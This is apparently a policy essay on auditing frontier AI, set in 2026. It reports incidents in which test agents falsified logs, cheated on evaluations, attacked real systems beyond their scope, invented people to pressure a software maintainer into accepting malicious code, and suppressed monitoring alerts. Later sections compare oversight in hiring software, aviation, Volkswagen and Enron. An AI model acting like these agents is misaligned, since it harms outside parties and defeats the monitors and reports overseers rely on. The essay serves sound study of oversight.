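In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found entries that agents had falsified. These were small, obvious experiments, and the investigators saw no sign that an agent had hidden anything important this way. But auditors usually treat logs as evidence about agents, and these agents had been practising how to alter their logs.

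OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while the private report had more than 100. METR says nothing else important to its conclusions is missing, apart from the gaps it points out. It also admits that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings.

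That summer, OpenAI held back some of its larger training runs while it raised the safety and security requirements for them. It restarted one large run on 28 August, two days after METR published. The investigators were not allowed to assess the company's fixes, so we cannot tell from their findings whether the new requirements would prevent a similar attack.

### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

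In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were safe, although no incident had prompted the review. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether misaligned models might act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report alongside METR's review and an internal one.

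METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as well as Anthropic's claim that its assessment would hold for some future models. Anthropic gave the reviewers drafts with and without redactions, so they could judge whether the hidden passages supported the argument.

However, METR could not verify many of Anthropic's factual claims and had to assume that the company was answering in good faith. It acknowledged that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review. If a safety argument depends on the developer never having rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, a reviewer can work out whether the conclusion follows from that claim, but needs the training records to find out whether the claim is true. METR also wanted outsiders to make their own risk assessments, which could start from different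 ideas about what might go wrong.

METR did a similar review in early 2026, of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), Anthropic shared a draft of its own internal review and five passages it had removed from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. The report changed during the review, so METR reviewed both the 11 February version and one it received on 3 March, and explained in an appendix how its two reviews differed. It expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with the later one, and promised an updated review if any other changes affected its opinions. This precaution is sensible because a company could otherwise obtain a favourable review of one document and publish another.

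### The British institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its best-known discovery of 2026 by accident. In July it was comparing two simulated computer networks on which AI agents had to solve a hacking exercise. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

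On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They stopped every run within an hour, then reviewed the transcripts with automated tools and by hand. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer, the volunteer who approves changes, to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. According to Scientific American, AISI called this sequence its clearest example yet of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

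Mythos 5 took part in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. Since both of Sol's actions came from a single run, Mythos 5 must have gone out of bounds in nine runs, or 21% of its total, compared with 3% for Sol. These percentages describe this batch of runs, but they are poor estimates of how either model would behave elsewhere, so they don't show that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely to misbehave. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. OpenAI says that Sol, too, reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. In several runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to think that the exercise had no permitted solution.

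AISI admits that its own choices contributed. It had allowed internet access when models were weaker and did not reconsider this quickly enough as they improved. It also had no monitoring designed for the exercise, so the behaviour went on for up to three days before general security monitoring detected it. AISI has since begun to restrict internet access, watch tests as they run and check that each exercise has a legitimate solution. It also said it would work with METR on an independent review, and in October it published a study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

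AISI drew on earlier incidents when it tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, this time using a fully simulated internet. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The targets were outside the scope of the exercise. When AISI rewrote the instructions to clarify which systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks.

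The 29.2% is open to interpretation, partly because Astra often asked for permission before attacking and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. A critic could say that AISI's reply authorised the attack, or at least did not forbid it. AISI could test this by making the reply refuse permission and counting the attacks that remain. The older models never asked for permission, so a vague reply cannot explain their attacks.

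AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. The figure also does not show how often this would happen with ordinary customers, because the filters were off and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. Comparing the models is more informative than any single rate, but the comparison would also be misleading if some models recognised the simulation more often than others.

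AISI published these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) first appeared. On 9 September, OpenAI had added a statement to the card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. AISI similarly says of its own method that past incidents are a good source of tests, but that how to find a kind of failure no earlier model has shown remains unsolved.

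### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on a technical judgement. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a skilled person ten hours in minutes, or fail it.

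OpenAI gave METR access to the final Sol model, to a version without its usual restrictions, and to the raw chain of thought. METR set the model a series of software tasks and looked for cheating. METR (2026) reports that it detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR then had to decide how to score the tasks on which Sol had cheated. R&D World, a trade publication, gives the estimates under each scoring rule.

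| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

A simplified example shows how much the scoring of cheating can change the measured horizon for the same behavior. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30% and the horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. If the evaluator excludes the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly 20 hours.

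Each rule also has a defect. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, when it may have found cheating easier. Leaving the attempts out removes some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out, and this explains why the confidence interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success measures how far the model can get by any means, which is a poor measure of programming skill but something that a person worried about break-ins might reasonably want to know.

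Even the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, could be too high if METR missed some cheating, because an undetected cheat counts as an honest success. In July the AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought. The estimate could also be too low if Sol could have legitimately solved some of the tasks it cheated on.

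The 11.3-hour estimate put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. The 270-hour estimate was far beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. METR said it did not regard any of the numbers as a robust measurement. This was probably the right decision, although it left people who wanted a single figure without one. A less careful evaluator could have applied the standard rule and published 11.3 hours without saying anything false.

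### Specialists who set up their tests wrongly

Tests by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models, have affected people outside the tests, as AISI's have. The firm clearly has technical skill. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and developed a working attack on it. But hacking exercises that Irregular had built for Anthropic left Claude models connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no access.

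Anthropic has identified four incidents, involving seven test runs, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target because they shared a name, then downloaded the company's user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Anthropic shares responsibility with Irregular, since it used these exercises regularly before releasing models and had not noticed the open connection either.

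The incidents also show how easily a search of the records can miss something. In July Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and they found three of the incidents. In August, before METR started its outside review, staff gathering transcripts for it realised that the search had missed a set. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

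Anthropic answered METR's questions for the review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in February and March. It did not yet know about the fourth incident, in which an early version of the model had attacked real systems in January. A company can therefore answer a reviewer honestly and still leave out something relevant, so assuming good faith does not solve the problem of verification. The incident does not refute a conclusion about catastrophic sabotage, which is a much more serious matter.

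Anthropic also had to withdraw its first explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Its evidence was that Claude had often said so in its chain of thought. Researchers later edited the evidence in the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, then reran Mythos 5 from various points. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it continue, and that the company should not have based such strong claims on what Claude said about its own beliefs.

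The same bias can make a monitor miss an attack. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release tests. It has since added exercises that resemble the incidents, including one that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted scope. In that exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way in about 30% of cases, although Anthropic is unsure how concerning that is, because the exercise really is a simulation. Anthropic also now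 requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. METR has a contract to investigate all four incidents over at least eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question. These terms are much closer to what METR had proposed than the six days it had at OpenAI.

Better precautions have not eliminated set-up errors. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. But in December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had kept the models off the internet this time,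 but a configuration error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Twelve successes in 12 attempts rule out, with 95% confidence, any success rate below about 78%, but only for an attacker who starts with that extra access. AISI disclosed the error with the results and plans to test the two starting points separately. Its failed prediction also suggests that experts who can measure a model well may still be poor at forecasting the next one.

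### A selected sample with no comparison group

None of the investigations had a comparison group, so we can't tell how much of what they found was due to the investigators' expertise. To measure what expertise adds, researchers would have to give the same Hugging Face transcripts to separate teams of specialists and capable generalists and compare their reports. The experiment with the hidden objective varied the teams' access to the model, so it doesn't answer this question either.

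Some findings needed little knowledge of AI. AISI's first warning came from ordinary security monitoring of network traffic, and a software maintainer outside the test stopped the malicious code. A generalist would have had more trouble seeing that 285 transcripts chosen for signs of intrusion were a skewed sample, or thinking to rerun a model on edited evidence. Anthropic's two accounts of its incidents come closest to a comparison. The company re-examined the same incidents with more time and better methods, and changed its conclusions about what had happened. That is evidence for thorough technical work, but both accounts came from experts, so they don't show how generalists would have done.

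No one can calculate from these cases how often an audit finds something serious. OpenAI let METR investigate an attack that Hugging Face had already made public, so there was certain to be something to find. AISI and Anthropic chose to disclose their own failures, and other organisations may have kept quiet about theirs. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, and the public never sees reviews that a company blocks. This selection could bias the record in either direction, because investigations that follow a known disaster make developers look more dangerous than they usually are, while reviews that a confident company invites and then approves make them look safer.

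## What happens when officials without technical staff do the checking?

New York City offers a rough comparison of specialists and generalists, because two public bodies there reviewed the same companies' audits of hiring software and reached very different results. In older industries, the overseers of Boeing's 737 MAX and Volkswagen's diesel cars employed engineers and still missed the most important problems.

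### How a check becomes a formality

Suppose a law requires every frontier AI developer to run an effective monitor and report on it once a year. The reports go to an official who is an able lawyer, but nobody on her staff has built or attacked a monitor. One developer sends her an 80-page report in which it claims that its monitor caught all 299 staged actions.

An official without technical staff can confirm that the report arrived on time, covers every topic the law lists and carries the right signature. She can't tell whether the 299 actions were a single upload repeated under 299 file names, or whether the monitor's alert threshold is the same on the live system as it was in the test. A developer with a poor monitor will therefore pass if its report meets those formal requirements.

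The official also has to accept the developer's choice of evidence, because she can only ask for records she knows about. If she has never heard of an alert threshold, she won't ask when the engineers last changed it. If she asks for "all relevant records", the developer may send ten million lines of logs that she can't read, or a ten-page summary with no way to verify it.

An official without technical staff will eventually face a question that the law doesn't answer, such as whether an agent that borrows a colleague's password has taken an unauthorised action. She will probably ask the developer's employees, who understand the question best, or write a rule about "material" incidents and let each developer decide which incidents are material. Either choice may seem sensible at the time, but it gives the developer control over a definition that affects the monitor's score.

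A good generalist may notice that two dates in the report conflict, question an engineer under oath or realise that she needs an expert. But she can't test the central claim that the monitor works.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers certain software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use such software to have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, to publish a summary of the results and to tell applicants about the software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York as the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

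The auditors compare how often the software favours different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate divided by the men's, called the impact ratio, is 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum and only requires employers to publish the figure.

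The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one breach. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department declined to investigate them all fully, so they remain potential breaches, and one company may account for several.

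A lack of expertise probably explains part of the gap. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department acknowledged its limited technical ability. The department had arranged for help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation but did not consistently ask for it, even when deciding whether the law covered a tool. It also did not use its own enforcement workbook.

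Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. A careful clerk could notice that results weren't posted, but would need some statistical training to see that an auditor used unsuitable data. So the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, because the Comptroller's team may have known more than the department's staff, worked harder, or both.

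The department mostly waited for complaints, and few came. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department replied that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But because the hotline failed to pass on most calls, the department would have seen little evidence either way.

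### Rules that let companies decide whether they apply

The 32 companies had all published an audit, so the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply. Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job listings of a broader group of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know whether about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Two employers could use identical software, but only the one that gave the score more weight would need an audit. An employer that posts nothing may not use such software, may consider itself exempt,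 or may have an audit it prefers to hide. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

Employers also have a financial reason to stay silent. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit with a bad ratio could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim.

Frontier AI has a similar problem wherever a developer decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold. For example, if Anthropic commissions no outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, readers can't tell whether the model fell below the threshold for review or Anthropic measured it badly.

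### Why the required audits did not help much

Local Law 144 required independent outside audits, so it is evidence that such audits can fail when nobody capable enforces the rules. Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Many of these audits had serious gaps, especially in the data on applicants' race and sex.

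Missing data can substantially change an audit's result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. It also advances 4 of 40 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 40 are women, the rate for women is 49 out of 140, or 35%, and the ratio falls to 0.7. An official who only confirms that the published ratio exceeds 0.8 will miss this possibility, which a statistician would ask about.

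The city also left many hard questions to the people it was regulating and their auditors. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules largely let auditors, or whoever sets their standards, decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease the software from a vendor, which has no duties under the law, and neither the employers nor their auditors usually have access to the software's inner workings or training data.

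In 2026 the city began to hire the missing specialists. In September the department announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The division will help build cases across the department's work, and it is too early to know how much attention it will give to hiring software. A settlement with the delivery company DoorDash suggests how the city may use the division. DoorDash has to set up a monitoring system that lets delivery workers send details of their trips to the department, and the division will look for violations in the data.

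### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has had engineers for decades, so the 737 MAX is an example of how a technical agency can lose its understanding of a particular system.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

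US law has long allowed the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The reasons are similar to those AI developers give for testing their own models. Boeing has far more engineers than the FAA can assign to it, and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best. If they handle the routine approvals, the FAA's specialists can concentrate on what is new or dangerous. The FAA delegated much of the work on the 737 MAX this way, including work on MCAS.

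For this to work, the FAA's specialists had to recognise which parts were new and dangerous. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, raising the most it could move the horizontal part of the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA engineers responsible for assessing the aircraft did not know about the change, so they did not understand how important this piece of work was and had little reason to take it back.

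Official inquiries largely agreed that the FAA's oversight was inadequate. In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS and had been too little involved to assess Boeing's certification work independently. In 2020, the majority staff of the US House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020).

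Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the committee also found the FAA had sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Hiring more engineers would not have solved that problem. An AI agency could employ excellent specialists and still approve a bad monitor if the developer didn't tell them about a change or their managers overruled them.

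### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Even regulators with good laboratories can rely too much on one predictable test. American regulators measured car emissions on rollers while the driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's cheating software could detect this pattern, so the cars passed for years.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. The US limit for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, was 0.07 grams per mile. In their 2014 report, the engineers gave these results for three cars:

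| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on a hilly rural route |

Both Volkswagens had met the emissions limit when tested on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory. The BMW's results made it unlikely that the instruments were faulty or that the limit was impossible for a diesel car to meet on the road.

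The university's engineers had found the excess but not its cause, and they could not order Volkswagen to explain it. California's Air Resources Board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took over. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them, but California's engineers tested the repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high. The two regulators then said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to defeat the test. The EPA said that about 482,000 cars in the United States were affected, with emissions of up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

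The EPA and California had technical staff, so this case is mainly evidence against fixed tests. But officials without specialists are especially likely to depend on fixed tests, because anyone can compare a score with a limit, while designing a test that the company does not expect takes skill. Fixed tests are weaker still for AI models, because a model may recognise a test even if no engineer designed it to.

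Outsiders also have a harder time getting access to an unreleased AI model than to a car. The university's engineers needed only black-box access, and they could get a Jetta without asking Volkswagen. To test an unreleased model that a developer uses internally, outsiders need either the developer's permission or a government that can compel access.

### A secret review in Washington

The US government has specialists who can test AI systems, and its newest review process draws on them. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers voluntarily give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The order creates no compulsory licence. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the process covers, in consultation with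 other officials. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects national security networks, so it almost certainly employs people who can judge how well a model breaks into computers.

Outsiders can't check how officials judge a model. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the White House has said it will keep the framework for these reviews secret, and the order does not require officials to disclose how they assess a model. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. But she wants the government to publish what triggers a review, how long one can last, and how many models it has reviewed and with what results. She points out that the US has done something similar with export rules for decades, publishing the encryption key lengths that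 made a product subject to control while keeping its assessment methods classified.

Suppose the NSA's group reviews ten models in a year, and the developers release all ten. The models may all have been safe, the developers may have quietly fixed faults that the reviewers found, or the tests may have been too easy. A member of Congress trying to find out which would be worse off than the official with the 80-page report, because she would have no report. The problem of null compliance would also recur, because if she heard nothing about an eleventh model, she couldn't tell whether the process didn't cover it, its developer had declined to take part, or the review was secret.

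De Mooy also expects that companies will be able to advertise that their models have completed the review. Customers would then know only that a review took place, much as New York's officials could see that an employer had posted an audit.

Even a very good pre-release review would miss some of the risk. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, so a 30-day check on models approaching release would not have prevented the attack unless it had also covered internal tests.

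### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026, shortly after technology executives signed the White House Accord, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. The task force is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and answers to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. It will also look at how the government learns of AI-related breaches and other incidents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

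Clayton has spent most of his career in corporate law and financial regulation. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) notes that he has no background in the technology industry. But Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports that he has an engineering degree. He also helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice. The other named leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist who runs the government's personnel office.

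The people who work for them matter more. Reports on the launch named no technical staff, but the force could borrow specialists from the intelligence agencies that Clayton oversees or from Michael's part of the Pentagon, so Clayton's career doesn't show that the force lacks expertise. The force's own report should be better evidence. If it repeats developers' figures without the test conditions, the force probably had nobody who could question the figures, or didn't listen to those who could.

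The force's mandate may be a bigger obstacle than its lack of skills. Trump wants it to keep America ahead in AI as well as protect Americans, and Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". A technical team inside such a body might find a serious fault and then have to persuade its leaders that fixing it was worth a delay, much as a safety team inside a developer might.

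### What officials can do that auditors cannot

Officials can compel a company to hand over evidence, take it to court and forbid it to sell a product. No auditor has these powers, and they are a strong argument for giving officials a central role. In the Volkswagen case, regulators finally got the admission by refusing to approve new models. In 2026, federal export controls took Anthropic's most capable models offline for 19 days by De Mooy's count, which an auditor could only have recommended.

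California is now using some of these powers against OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. He says this created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. His office counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

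According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company's spokesman also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published, its stronger safeguards and its willingness to share information with the state.

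Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that California wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. The state also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and any profits from the practices it objects to. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI, so the order would matter much more.

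A state can also use employees' accounts directly, but Apollo Research may be unable to publish what OpenAI's employees tell it. In a lawsuit, the state can question employees under oath and ask a judge to enforce its demands for records.

But a legal demand doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, a judge may be able to force the company to provide more, but the state still has to know what to demand. A specialist could ask for the alert threshold on each day of the attack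 and a list of every agent run that the monitor did not cover. The state could more easily challenge a vague answer to such a precise request.

The complaint also draws on other people's technical work. For example, Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If he wins an order for better monitoring, California will need someone to find out whether the new monitor works. The judge will face the same 99% claim that an auditor would, probably with an expert witness on each side.

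An official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The commission can demand documents and bring cases against companies that deceive consumers. Its chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he has to investigate these companies while helping to keep the country's AI industry ahead of its rivals.

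### Outside auditors, government specialists or both

These three cases are evidence of what can go wrong when generalist officials do the checking, but they can't show how often that happens, because people remember them for their failures. They are also evidence against relying only on outside auditors or only on government specialists.

New York required outside auditors, but the department that received their work rarely questioned it. In the 737 MAX case, the government's specialists delegated too much and knew too little about the flight control system involved in the crashes. Volkswagen's deception was discovered because outsiders ran an unexpected test, government engineers followed it up, and officials with the power to block sales insisted on an explanation. If any of these three steps had been missing, Volkswagen might have hidden the deception for much longer.

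A government that relies on outside auditors needs fewer specialists of its own than one that does all the testing, and even two could help considerably. Suppose the official with the 80-page report hires a statistician and a security engineer. The statistician asks for the results of every batch of tests, including those the developer left out. The engineer suspects that the monitor struggles with commands hidden inside longer scripts, and asks to test it on five of them. If the monitor misses half of such commands and the trials are independent, there is a 97% chance that it will miss at least one of the five. If it does, the official will know that the perfect score was misleading, but not how often agents hide commands this way in practice.

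Two specialists couldn't search a developer's training records for signs that it had rewarded deception, or keep up with every kind of attack. Outside auditors, or a much larger state body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would have to do most of that work. But the two could tell the official which audits to doubt, what to demand in a subpoena and how to write a definition that the developer can't reinterpret in its own favor. They would also need the right to record their objections where people outside the agency could read them, because the FAA's experience shows that managers can overrule the specialists they employ.

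If a government can afford only one of these at first, a small technical staff is probably the better choice, because its members can design the audit requirement and recognise weak audits. New York started with audits, and employers had been publishing them for three years by the time it announced its 36 specialists.

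## Can auditors be independent of the companies that pay them or let them in?

New York's law called for independent auditors of hiring software, but employers picked and paid those auditors. Frontier AI developers also choose who examines them, and Anthropic pays one of its evaluators directly. Auditors working on such terms sometimes still report unwelcome findings. But in the best experiment on the question, pollution auditors in India filed far fewer false reports when someone other than the companies they audited chose them, paid them and re-checked their work.

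### The ties that can bend a finding

Suppose the auditor of the monitor finds that it misses 3% of unauthorised actions, though the developer claims at most 1%. She can write that the claim is false, or that the monitor "performed broadly as described". Her fee is one reason to prefer the gentler wording, because the developer can hire somebody else next year. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report might wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" Losing one client would cost her 1% of her income if she had 100 clients of equal size, but a third if she had only three.

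An auditor who takes no fee from a developer still depends on it for future access. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier research on how this dependence can make evaluators avoid findings that might lead the developer to withdraw access, even if nobody threatens them. They studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding and model access were never more than partly independent. This finding follows partly from their definition, which counts the risk of losing access as a loss of independence.

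An auditor's other business with the developer can threaten its independence more than the audit fee does. A firm that earns $1 million from an audit and $20 million from a consulting contract has $21 million to lose. Shares also give an auditor something to lose. If she used to work for the developer and still holds $2 million of its shares, a report that lowers their value by 1% costs her $20,000. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually have to wait before they can sell their shares, so she may not be able to remove this conflict by selling.

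An auditor's past or future jobs can bias her for or against a developer. If she used to work there, she may feel loyal to her former colleagues or resent them, and if she hopes to work there next year, she has a reason to stay on good terms with the company now. An auditor at a non-profit may depend on a donor who also owns part of the developer. Anyone who spends months in a company's offices will probably make friends there.

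These ties can affect even an honest auditor's judgment. An audit involves dozens of small decisions, such as whether an alert that arrives a minute late counts as a catch. If the auditor gives the developer the benefit of the doubt each time, the reported miss rate can fall from 3% to 1% without her making a false statement.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy company in Texas, went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of hiding debts and inflating its profits. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

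Andersen staff also had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked for Andersen. The firm did internal audit work for Enron too, so it was partly checking its own work. A US Senate subcommittee criticised Enron's board in 2002 for allowing this.

Andersen had experts who could see the problem, but it also had a reason to ignore them. One of its specialists, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's accounting, and in 2001, after Enron complained about him, Andersen removed him from overseeing that work.

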